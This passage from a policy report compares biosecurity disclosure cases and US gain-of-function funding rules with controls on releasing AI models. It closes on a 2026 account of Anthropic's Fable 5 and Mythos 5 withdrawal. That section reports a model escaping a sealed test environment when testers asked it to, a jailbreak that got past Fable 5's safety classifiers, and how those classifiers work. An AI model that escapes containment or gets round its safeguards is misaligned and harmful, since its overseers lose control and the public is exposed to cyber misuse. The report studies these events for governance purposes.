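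|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza virus (2005) | Possible misuse of a virus that had killed tens of millions | The journals, using their own editorial authority | A brief security review just before publication | Nothing |
| Horsepox (2018) | Possible help for someone trying to recreate smallpox | The journal, using its own editorial authority | More than a year from the first announcement to publication | Nothing |
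| Botulinum toxin (2013) | A toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to stop | The authors and the journal, after consulting US agencies | About 14 months from the first paper to the sequence's release | The toxin's sequence, until December 2014 |
| Early coronavirus sequences (2020–2021) | Evidence about the start of the pandemic | The submitters, under the archive's rules | Deleted about three months after submission | The raw data, for about a year |
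| DNA screening study (2025) | Data and code that could help someone get round safety checks | The authors, with the journal's agreement | Up to two years of deliberation | Sensitive data and code, still available only by application |

### The 1918 influenza virus

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed an estimated 50 million people. In October 2005, American government scientists and their colleagues completed the virus's genetic sequence in a paper in Nature and reported in Science that they had rebuilt the live virus. They wanted to learn why it had been so deadly. Health officials asked the newly formed NSABB for its opinion shortly before publication, and the board supported publishing. The journals judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*

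Thirty-two editors, most of them at American journals, agreed in 2003 to change or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their potential benefit to society. The agreement was voluntary, and editors rarely found papers it applied to. Rappert reports that the American Society for Microbiology's journals sent 3 manuscripts out of a sample of 16,000 for extra security review. The Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 as having dual-use potential and rejected none of them for that reason.

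These numbers could mean that dangerous papers are very rare, but Rappert thought they also gave reason to doubt the reviews. The review procedures did not specify how to estimate future harms and benefits or weigh them against each other. Many scientific bodies also believed that researchers didn't know how others could misuse their work, and authors who don't see a danger won't alert editors to it.

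Anyone can read the papers on the reconstructed 1918 virus, but the US government restricts the virus itself. Resnik (2024), in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, lists it among 68 types of organisms and toxins that American laboratories may possess, use or transfer only under special rules. A person who downloads a model's weights, by contrast, already has the working model.

### The arguments over horsepox

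David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta synthesised horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox that does not cause significant disease in people. The drug company Tonix funded the research because it hoped to develop a smallpox vaccine. Evans described the work to a WHO committee in November 2016, and the journal PLOS ONE published it in January 2018. Critics feared that the paper would make it easier for someone to recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980.

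In *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, the biosecurity researchers Diane DiEuliis and Gigi Kwik Gronvall set out the case for publication. Evans's team thought that a vaccine based on horsepox might have fewer side effects than the existing smallpox vaccine, which can cause heart problems. It might also work in one dose, whereas an alternative vaccine needed two. Researchers might also use the virus to carry other vaccines or to treat cancer. DiEuliis and Gronvall accepted that nobody could predict which of these uses would succeed, but argued that science had generally gained from being open to a wide range of ideas.

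They also considered the paper a poor guide to making smallpox. Horsepox and smallpox differ in important ways, and much of the information was already in the scientific literature. They expected the paper to give extra help only to experienced people. If smallpox did reappear, doctors would recognise it quickly, and the United States had enough vaccine for most of its population.

Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, thought the work on a horsepox vaccine was not worth the risk. He argued that the scientific case for the vaccine was weak and the business case even weaker, so the work was unlikely to lead to a licensed product. He also questioned whether a private company should be able to sponsor such research without proper oversight.

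The two sides disagreed mainly about the benefits. DiEuliis and Gronvall answered doubts about a new vaccine by pointing out that stockpiled vaccines expire and that the government may replace them with something better. But they left it to the government to decide whether it needed a horsepox vaccine, so they were arguing for having the option. Their point about experienced readers is less reassuring than it sounds, because those readers are the most able to act on what they read. Vaccine stockpiles could limit the damage from an attack, though they would not help everyone in countries without them.

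The research was reviewed earlier than in the H5N1 case. Before there was a manuscript, the university's biosafety committee discussed the work and the team consulted Canadian health officials. But horsepox was not a regulated pathogen, and DiEuliis and Gronvall noted that American rules on dual-use research would not necessarily have covered the project if it had taken place in the United States. The journal decided whether to publish, and its own dual-use committee approved the paper.

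### A botulinum toxin sequence withheld for fourteen months

Botulinum toxin causes botulism, a disease that paralyses muscles, including those needed for breathing. Doctors treat it with antitoxins, each of which works against particular types of the toxin. In October 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported in The Journal of Infectious Diseases that bacteria from a baby with botulism produced a toxin that the available antitoxins did not seem to stop. They called it type H, and it would have been the first new type in more than 40 years.

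Scientists who describe a new gene normally put its sequence in a public database. Barash and Arnon withheld the sequence of a new toxin gene because someone might use it to produce the toxin, which doctors could not treat. They consulted several US government agencies, and the journal's editors agreed to publish without the sequence until a treatment was available. This let doctors learn that the toxin existed without giving anyone the information needed to copy it.

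No law required the researchers to withhold the sequence. They wanted to, and few people outside their group had seen it. They accepted that most laboratories would have to do without it for a while, so they did not need an access system like the one planned for the H5N1 papers.

Other specialists could not properly check whether the toxin was a new type, and some questioned the name. In December 2014, a team that included scientists from the US Food and Drug Administration published the bacterium's genome, including the toxin gene. They described the toxin as a mosaic of two known types. In 2015, a team led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that an existing antitoxin against one of those types neutralised the new toxin. It is unclear whether early results from those tests prompted the release of the sequence.

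If the antitoxin would have worked all along, withholding the sequence prevented less harm than the authors expected, and it may have delayed the research that corrected them. They could not have known this in 2013. Their plan also had an advantage over open-ended secrecy, because it restricted the sequence only until doctors had a treatment, when there would be little reason to keep withholding it.

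### Coronavirus sequences deleted at the submitters' request

In 2021, Jesse Bloom, a virologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle, found that a set of samples from Wuhan University was no longer in the Sequence Read Archive, NIH's public database of raw genetic data. He was looking for data from the first weeks of the COVID-19 epidemic in Wuhan, and a table in an earlier paper had listed the samples as part of the archive.

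The archive also kept its data on commercial cloud services. Bloom found some of the deleted files still on Google's and used them to reconstruct partial sequences of 13 early viruses. He posted a preprint in June 2021 and published the work in Molecular Biology and Evolution later that year. The sequences supported his view that viruses from Wuhan's Huanan seafood market did not represent all those circulating early in the epidemic, but they did not settle where the virus came from.

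NIH confirmed that the Wuhan researchers had submitted the data in March 2020 and asked NIH to withdraw it that June, saying they had updated it, were submitting it to another database and wanted to avoid confusion between versions. Under the archive's rules, submitters keep the rights to their data and can have it withdrawn, so NIH staff did not have to decide whether the deletion was good for science or public health.

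Bloom suggested in his preprint that the researchers had wanted to hide the data. A Chinese health official said in July 2021 that a journal had cut the passage mentioning the archive from the researchers' paper, so they saw no reason to keep the data there. The data appeared in a Chinese database the same month. The official's explanation and the one the researchers gave NIH could both be true, and neither proves nor rules out Bloom's suspicion.

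The researchers' paper, which included a table of the mutations they had found, had remained available throughout. Anyone who read the table closely could have learned something about the missing viruses. Hardly anyone did, because scientists who study the virus's origins usually search databases and had no reason to read a paper about a diagnostic test.

For about a year, the deletion hid the sequences from people who didn't know what to look for, until one expert noticed a gap and searched for copies. Nobody had deleted these sequences as a safety measure, and public databases already held many very similar ones. But an archive that deleted a dangerous sequence in the same way would face the same problem with surviving copies.

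### A DNA screening study with three tiers of access

Companies that make DNA to order check their customers and the sequences those customers request, to avoid supplying the material for a dangerous toxin or virus. In the study summarised in *The Paraphrase Project*, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, with ten colleagues, tested whether the companies' screening software could recognise proteins that AI tools had redesigned. They found a weakness and worked with four companies to correct it.

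The team borrowed a practice from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually keep it secret until the software's maker fixes it. According to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team began in late 2023, worked confidentially with companies and biosecurity organisations, and published the study only after companies had widely adopted the improvements. In mid-2024 the team told an international association of DNA manufacturers, which has more than 40 members in ten countries, about the problem and the new software.

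In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann said the first fixes to the software took a week or two and the first paper about a month. After extending the study, the team spent between a year and a half and nearly two years deciding what to include in the published version. Some of the experts they consulted thought nobody could build good defences without full disclosure. Others thought the possible consequences were so serious that scientists should never share such information.

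The team released a cautious preprint in December 2024. When they submitted the study to Science, the peer reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details the team had left out. The authors did not want to publish these, but without them other scientists could not check or build on all of the work. They proposed that an outside organisation hold the details and review requests for them indefinitely, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, agreed. Its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, was one of the study's authors.

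The journal Science accepted the arrangement. Microsoft Research believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to dangerous information.

To decide what to restrict, the researchers asked what a malicious person might do with each item and whether publishing it would make this any easier than it already was. AI developers apply the same marginal-risk test to model weights. The test also favoured openness, because it let the researchers publish anything that added no risk. Alexanian said much of the information missing from the preprint went back into the final paper.

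The team sorted the rest into three tiers. The lowest contains the redesigned protein sequences, the next adds the results of screening them, and the highest contains the software the team used. Alexanian thought the first might save a malicious person a little work, the second more, and the third a good deal. A scientist who needs only the sequences can receive them without the software.

### How applicants get the data

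Applicants to IBBIS give their identity, their affiliation and how they intend to use the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. If the committee approves, the applicant signs an agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to disclose it, and then receives the data.

The checks are based on those that DNA manufacturers already make on their customers. Alexanian said the team had thought more about what should disqualify applicants than about what should qualify them, and that most researchers with a reason to use the data should not find it hard to qualify. Affiliation with a recognised institution is the simplest evidence, but applicants without one can explain why. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply if they think it has made a mistake.

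This makes the scheme fairer to independent researchers and scientists at little-known universities than a fixed list of approved institutions would be. But a dishonest applicant who receives a list of reasons can use it to prepare a better application. The committee has to rely on its members to notice this, as an editor notices when someone resubmits a rejected paper.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing and distributing the material permanently. The endowment is modelled on that of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI, which is meant to last as long as the university. If IBBIS can no longer do the work, a trusted organisation is to take over. The scheme also allows restricted material to be released once the danger has passed, as happened with the botulinum sequence.

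The H5N1 advisers had wanted nearly all of this. It was possible in 2025 because IBBIS was willing to run the system, Microsoft paid for it, and the authors could take as long as they needed. Unlike Fouchier and Kawaoka, they had also chosen the restrictions themselves, and no government had to agree to the plan first.

The DNA manufacturers who most needed the study's help had already received it, since they could install the improved software without seeing the data behind it. Laboratories that monitor bird flu might have needed the withheld details themselves. IBBIS mainly has to serve scientists who want to repeat or extend the research, a smaller group that can usually wait for a decision. The scheme may be harder to use for a finding that hospitals around the world need within days.

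IBBIS also loses much of its control once it approves an application. An approved scientist has a copy of the files and could break the contract by passing them on. IBBIS would have no way to retrieve them, and a recipient who had never applied would not be bound by the contract. Still, the arrangement reduces the number of people with copies and gives IBBIS a record of who they are, which makes a leak less likely and easier to trace.

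It is unclear how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has approved, or whether anyone has misused the material, so outsiders cannot judge how well the committee distinguishes honest applicants from dishonest ones. In October 2025, Alexanian described the scheme as a pilot. She hoped that a good number of researchers would get access, and that those who tried and failed would tell IBBIS why. IBBIS was already discussing similar arrangements with other groups that had sensitive results from AI and biology.

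James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer that took part in the study, pointed out that the study's AI tools were already two years old when the paper appeared. He wanted a team to repeat the research every six months. If each round took almost two years to clear for publication, the results would be out of date by the time they were published. The next team could shorten the delay by using an existing access system instead of designing one.

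### Applications for other data and tools

Scientists in other fields were already used to applying for data. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, note that people who want to use human genome data generally have to meet strict conditions. GISAID, a database of influenza genomes and other pathogen data, requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms.

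These schemes differ in what they protect and how closely they check applicants. Controls on human genomes mainly protect the donors' privacy. An institutional email address shows that an applicant has an account at a university or company, but little about what they plan to do. IBBIS also asks applicants about their purpose, and its committee considers whether they could use the material to cause harm.

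An author who wants to restrict a dataset may have trouble finding anyone to hold it. Staff at Dryad, a public repository for research data of all kinds, check every submission for sensitive material. If they decide not to publish something, they refer the author to repositories with tighter controls, according to the National Academies' *Potential Solutions and Considerations for Implementation* (2025). A working paper from the policy research organisation RAND found that many institutions have no systematic way to decide whether to disclose dangerous biological information. It proposes a two-part assessment for scientists, funders and research managers.

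Carter and Butchello propose extending tiered access to AI tools that help scientists design or analyse biological material. They sort the tools into four levels of risk. Developers could release the lowest-risk tools to everyone, but users of the other tools would have to show a legitimate purpose, with stricter checks at each higher level. Carter and Butchello developed the framework from interviews with people who had run or considered such schemes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published it.

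They recommend easier terms for people who use a tool through an API, since the developer keeps control of it. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a version of it through an API, but people must show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation to download the weights. IBBIS has no equivalent of an API for its data, because a scientist who wants to repeat the study needs the files.

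Keeping the weights private may not be enough if the developer publishes the training data and code. Carter and Butchello point out that a skilled person with these and enough computing power can build an equivalent model. They therefore suggest that a developer who trained a tool on private data could control access to the data instead.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes five levels of control for new data about pathogens. It would leave most biological data open and restrict only the small part that could give AI models dangerous abilities. The proposal draws on two models, ESM3 and Evo 2, whose developers left certain virus data out of training. Both performed worse on tasks involving those viruses. If a model was never trained on the restricted data, its developer could publish the weights with less risk.

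NTI thinks redacting data that are already public is unlikely to work, and recommends managing access to the much larger datasets that laboratories will produce in the coming years. It has not settled how much data these access controls should cover. Limiting them to data on pathogens that infect people would inconvenience fewer scientists, but a model might also learn something dangerous from other biological data.

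## US gain-of-function rules from 2012 to 2026, from reviewing papers to refusing funds

IBBIS controls access to results that scientists have already produced. After the H5N1 dispute, the US government began to intervene before experiments took place, by deciding which research on dangerous pathogens it would fund. It started reviewing certain funding proposals in 2012, and in July 2026 it banned federal funding for a whole category of research.

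| Step | Research covered | Who reviewed it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012, dual-use policy | Work with any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins that was likely to have one of seven effects, such as easier spread | The funding agency | Unclassified research with federal funding |
| February 2013, H5N1 framework | Work likely to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals | HHS, above the level of NIH | HHS funding for H5N1 research, and for H7N9 flu from August 2013 |
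| October 2014, funding pause | Work likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals | Nobody, though agency heads could make urgent exceptions | All federal agencies |
| 2017, pandemic pathogen framework | Work likely to produce a highly transmissible and highly virulent human pathogen | HHS | HHS funding, while the pause continued at other agencies |
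| May 2024 policy | Work likely to produce a pathogen that could spread uncontrollably and cause moderate to severe disease, plus a wider class of dual-use research | The department paying for it, in the most dangerous cases | All federal funding |
| May 2025, executive order | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research | Funding agencies, which suspended or ended projects | Federal funding at home and abroad |
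| July 2026 policy | Work that could make a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and seriously harm society | One review body for the whole government | Federal funding, plus some duties for other research at funded institutions |

### The case for deciding before the experiment

Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) treats the NSABB's March 2012 meeting on the H5N1 papers as the start of a wider debate about the experiments themselves.

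A funder can refuse a proposal before the virus is made. If nobody else pays for the work, there is no virus to escape and no method to redact. By the time a manuscript reaches a journal, the virus exists and could escape from the laboratory, and the whole team knows how to make it. Funders also have power over applicants, whereas HHS could only ask the journals for help.

The drawback is that reviewers have to predict the result. Several American rules applied to work "reasonably anticipated" to produce a dangerous pathogen. Some researchers objected that nobody can know a pathogen's properties in advance, or the experiment would be unnecessary. Epstein, a biosecurity researcher at RAND, replied that it makes no sense to finish a project to learn whether anyone should have started it.

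Epstein is right about the timing, but reviewers will still make some wrong predictions. A funder can limit the damage by telling scientists when to stop, as NIH did in a grant for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The researchers had to halt the work and report back if a modified virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original.

### The first rules and the 2014 pause

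The March 2012 policy would have applied to both H5N1 projects when the researchers first proposed them. The funding agency would have weighed the risks and benefits, reviewed a plan to reduce the risks, and refused funding if the plan was inadequate. But Epstein points out that the policy held research that could start a pandemic to the same standard as research with much less severe risks.

HHS set a higher standard for H5N1 in February 2013. It would fund an experiment covered by the new framework only if the proposal met all seven of these criteria:

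- The virus could arise through natural evolution.
- The research addresses a question of high significance to public health.
- No feasible, less risky method would answer the question.
- The laboratory can manage the safety risks to its workers and the public.
- It can also manage the security risks, such as theft or misuse.
- The researchers expect to share the results broadly, so that global health benefits.
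- The type of funding allows proper oversight of the research and of how the scientists communicate it.

Epstein considers the first criterion the most important and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a scientist built a virus that would almost certainly never appear in nature, studying it would do little to prepare anyone for a natural outbreak, and it could cause an outbreak mainly by escaping from the scientist's laboratory.

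HHS reviewed these proposals above the level of NIH, to reduce the conflict of interest that arises when an agency judges research it wants to fund. HHS's refusal was binding, but NIH could still decline to fund a proposal that HHS had approved.

In 2014, accidents at federal laboratories drew attention to safety. Staff at NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had shipped live anthrax samples that were supposed to be inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a milder flu virus with H5N1. These institutions should have had some of the best safety procedures in the country, though none of the accidents involved a newly made pandemic pathogen.

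A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group then asked researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had objectively assessed the risks and benefits. Another group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that such research was essential and could be safe. They added that its risks and benefits are hard to assess accurately because its results are often unexpected. This warning is fair, but it applies to the promised benefits as much as to the risks.

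That September, the White House gave universities and other institutions their own duties under the dual-use rules. In October it paused funding for the riskiest work on influenza, MERS and SARS viruses. The pause covered every agency, so scientists could not take a blocked proposal to another one.

### Four reviews in seven years

In January 2017 the White House set out the terms for ending the pause, and HHS adopted a framework based on them that December. The framework required reviewers to consider the pathogen an experiment would produce, regardless of which organism the scientists started with. It exempted surveillance and vaccine development, and added an explicit comparison of risks and benefits. It also replaced the promise to share results broadly with a promise to communicate them "responsibly", so HHS could again fund a project whose details might have to be withheld from journals.

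HHS reviewed only four proposals under this framework in about seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous parts of a third, and rejected the fourth. Epstein reports that the small number of reviews surprised people who had helped write the policy.

A survey of biosafety professionals suggests that the reviewers may have missed some projects. Of 361 respondents to the question, 63 said their institutions did research that might create pathogens of this kind. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition. To Epstein, either biosafety staff did not understand the rules or most of the research was escaping review, and neither possibility was reassuring. The framework depended on someone recognising a dangerous proposal and sending it to HHS.

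### The 2024 policy and the executive order that overtook it

The COVID-19 pandemic and concern about American funding for research in Wuhan led to another revision. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research there, and Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, denied it. According to Epstein, they disagreed because Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it only for work that needed the special HHS review.

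In December 2022, Congress told the White House science office to establish or update a single policy on such research. The office released it in May 2024. The rules were narrower than an earlier proposal, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). They were still broader than the 2017 framework because they included pathogens that cause only moderate disease and ended the exemptions for surveillance and vaccines. But they left out the "No Blue Sky" principle, and Epstein feared that scientists could now justify building an implausible pathogen by promising knowledge that might be useful someday.

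The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. That week, President Trump issued an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function" research that called for a replacement. According to a notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH announced in June that it would end funding for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend funding everywhere else until the new policy was ready.

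NIH and other agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is not an obvious candidate for a sudden pandemic.

### What the government will no longer fund

The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. The United States Government policy bans federal funding for research that tries to produce one of seven outcomes, does produce it or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the research could also seriously harm society. The outcomes are:

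- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it;
- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The first of these includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. The last would probably rule out federal money for a project like the 2005 reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus.

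The policy also bans funding for life-science research in countries of concern or by listed foreign institutions and people outside the United States. Before funding other foreign projects, the agency must decide whether local oversight is good enough.

NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. HHS had been able to reject individual proposals since 2013, but under the new policy a proposal that meets the definition of such research cannot be approved. The government also presents the policy as a move from lists of pathogens to an assessment of risk. The old dual-use rules did rely on a list, but HHS had already stopped using one for its most dangerous projects in 2017.

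### Review and penalties

A scientist who applies for federal life-science funding must state in writing whether the project is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research. If it might become so, the scientist and a review committee at the institution assess its risks and benefits. If the agency wants to fund the project, they also write a plan to keep it from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. The proposal then goes to a single review body for the whole government, which has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation. The funding agency decides whether to fund the project.

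The review body is more independent than the HHS panel was, because it serves every agency and must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. However, the funding agencies set it up, and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts. It must publish a yearly report on its recommendations. It may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not dangerous, which could catch some projects of the kind that never reached HHS under the 2017 framework.

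Scientists whose work unexpectedly becomes dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise or report it, they can lose their current funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. The government may treat one employee's violation as the institution's own. Funding recipients must also accept that compliance affects whether the government pays them. This lets the government use the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for federal money.

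### Publication, secrecy and AI

The policy leaves journals free to publish. It recommends that they consider stricter checks than ordinary peer review for manuscripts about potentially dangerous work. If a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions, any limits their funding places on information, and the status of their institution's review.

The government has more influence over what researchers release. A project's risk plan can include strict cybersecurity, controls on transferring technology, and a warning to the journal before researchers submit a paper. Institutions must avoid publishing information that would compromise national security. The policy also counts an "information hazard" as a possible serious harm to society, so reviewers can consider the danger of the knowledge itself. But it has no system for sharing withheld details with approved scientists, which both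 sides of the NSABB urgently wanted in 2012.

Under the policy, scientists can use federal money to develop biological software or design a new agent on a computer, unless the work involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Applying them at that point partly closes a gap that Epstein found in the 2024 rules, which covered changes to existing pathogens but not a new one designed from scratch, perhaps with AI.

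The White House will also convene an interagency group to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this with an open letter from the month before, in which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and others asked Congress to require screening of DNA orders. That requirement would apply to people who build a design without a federal grant, who are not subject to the funding ban.

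### The November deadline

Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to publish guidance for institutions, so CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the planned start. It is unclear whether the agencies met either deadline. The policy also gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue guidance specific to each agency, and institutions have until the same day to set up their review committees.

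NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects suspended in 2025 on hold until the guidance and the review body are both in place. A delay in either would therefore not let dangerous research resume, and it would mainly hurt scientists whose projects the reviewers would have approved.

### Objections from scientists

Some supporters of stricter rules worry about the wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls on this research, expects the results to range from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials apply the policy (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). He had cautiously supported the 2025 executive order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts already found its wording vague and too broad.

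The United States Government now has one policy in place of several that it describes as complex and subjective. It calls the new policy "a single, clear standard", but the central terms are unclear. Scientists must distinguish work with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, which is banned, from work that "could potentially" have that outcome, which reviewers may allow. They must also consider "epistemic" risks, which the policy never defines. In one place the policy lets agencies fund potentially dangerous work after review, but its definition of the risk plan rules out using the plan to allow such work. The agencies' guidance could resolve many of these problems.

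Gigi Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins biosecurity researcher who had defended publication of the horsepox paper, said in the same news report that she thinks the policy is intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious diseases. She had been "cautiously optimistic" about the 2024 rules because they seemed designed to avoid a chilling effect (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said that the overwhelming majority of biomedical research brings enormous benefits and that the framework reserves the closest scrutiny for extraordinary risks (MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research*). The government also denies that it intends to impede research or its publication, but the policy could still discourage research. A scientist who could lose federal funding for five years for misjudging an experiment has good reason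 to choose a different subject, and the suspended tuberculosis projects suggest that officials may interpret the danger broadly.

The American Society for Microbiology, which now calls itself ASM, supports strong oversight but warned that shutting down the broad categories in the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead.

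The government replies that the policy does not prohibit essential medical products or defences against bioterrorism. Officials can also request a 30-day review for work that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. This would help during an outbreak, but much of the useful research happens earlier, when scientists are trying to learn which animal viruses might infect people. Those projects would normally have to wait for the full review, and the 30-day review does not lift the ban. However, Segal's alternative of better facilities would reduce accidents without stopping anyone from misusing a published method.

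### Private money and the comparison with AI

None of these policies lets the government stop a privately funded experiment. Epstein explains that the executive branch would need authority from Congress, which could have granted it in the 2022 law but limited that law to federally funded research. The 2026 policy acknowledges this gap and leaves it to a working group.

The government has some influence through institutions. A university that receives federal life-science money must look for dangerous gain-of-function research in all its laboratories and report privately funded cases every year. A company without federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though ignoring them could hurt its chances of getting federal funding later. The government has even less influence over a foreign laboratory with its own funding. Tonix paid for the horsepox research in Canada,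 so the American ban would not have stopped it. *Beyond Fauci* (Patnaik, 2026) describes oversight worldwide as overwhelmingly national and fragmented.

Reviewing an experiment before it starts corresponds to reviewing an AI model before training, when the developer can still leave dangerous material out of the data. Reviewers can also assess the model after training, before the developer publishes the weights. They can then test the finished model instead of predicting what it will do, and a refusal still keeps the weights from the public.

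Applying the American funding rules to AI would give the government little control over whether a model is trained or published. Private investors and company revenue pay for most leading models, so their developers could do both without a federal grant. To stop a release, the government would need a power that does not depend on funding, such as a licensing requirement.

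## Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026, a complete withdrawal and the turn to licensing

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that export law required it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic closed both models to everyone within hours and reopened them on 1 July. It had never published their weights, so users had no copies to run in the meantime.

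### A preview for selected organisations

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) describes the test results that alarmed the company. The model found security flaws in all operating systems and browsers. When testers asked it to try to escape from a sealed-off computer environment, it succeeded and emailed one of its developers to tell him. Anthropic warned that this ability made the model too risky to distribute widely (Fortune, 2026).

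Someone who finds a security flaw can repair it or use it to break in, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have the model first. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it gave access to 20 organisations and later to 150, including banks, software makers and communications companies. These organisations could send requests to the model but never received its weights, whereas the scientists whom IBBIS approves get the files and could pass them on.

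The government already had some influence over who could use the model. In early June, Anthropic said the administration was allowing it to expand access, according to *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*, a news item from NAM, an American manufacturers' association.

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had guardrails that passed requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Only Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

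Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the main safeguard as a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to help detect and study attempts to bypass the safeguards. Both the classifiers and the data retention depended on keeping the weights private.

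### The letter of 12 June

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch. It barred access by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

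Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans as well. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had acted because they had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found the jailbreak, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the concern with the White House.

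The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's version, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that export controls were a last resort after Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

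Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws. It later tested older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported that they could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too.

If these results are right, the jailbreak added almost no risk. Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted its models back, but other researchers could repeat the tests on the models that were still available. Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. Its statement does not mention the request that Sacks described, so it is unclear whether the company turned down a reasonable chance to fix the problem first.

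The jailbreak is an even weaker reason for withdrawing Mythos 5. The organisations using that model had fewer safeguards to bypass, because Anthropic had vetted them and wanted them to look for security flaws. Officials may also have worried about partners abroad, since Glasswing had expanded to 15 countries. When Lutnick eased the restrictions, he wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the risk that a model could reach people who should not have it.

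### Harm to defenders and allies

Ordinary users lost their best model but could still use Anthropic's others. The Glasswing partners lost more, since Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reported that governments allied with the United States were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the model had stunted allies' cyber capabilities.

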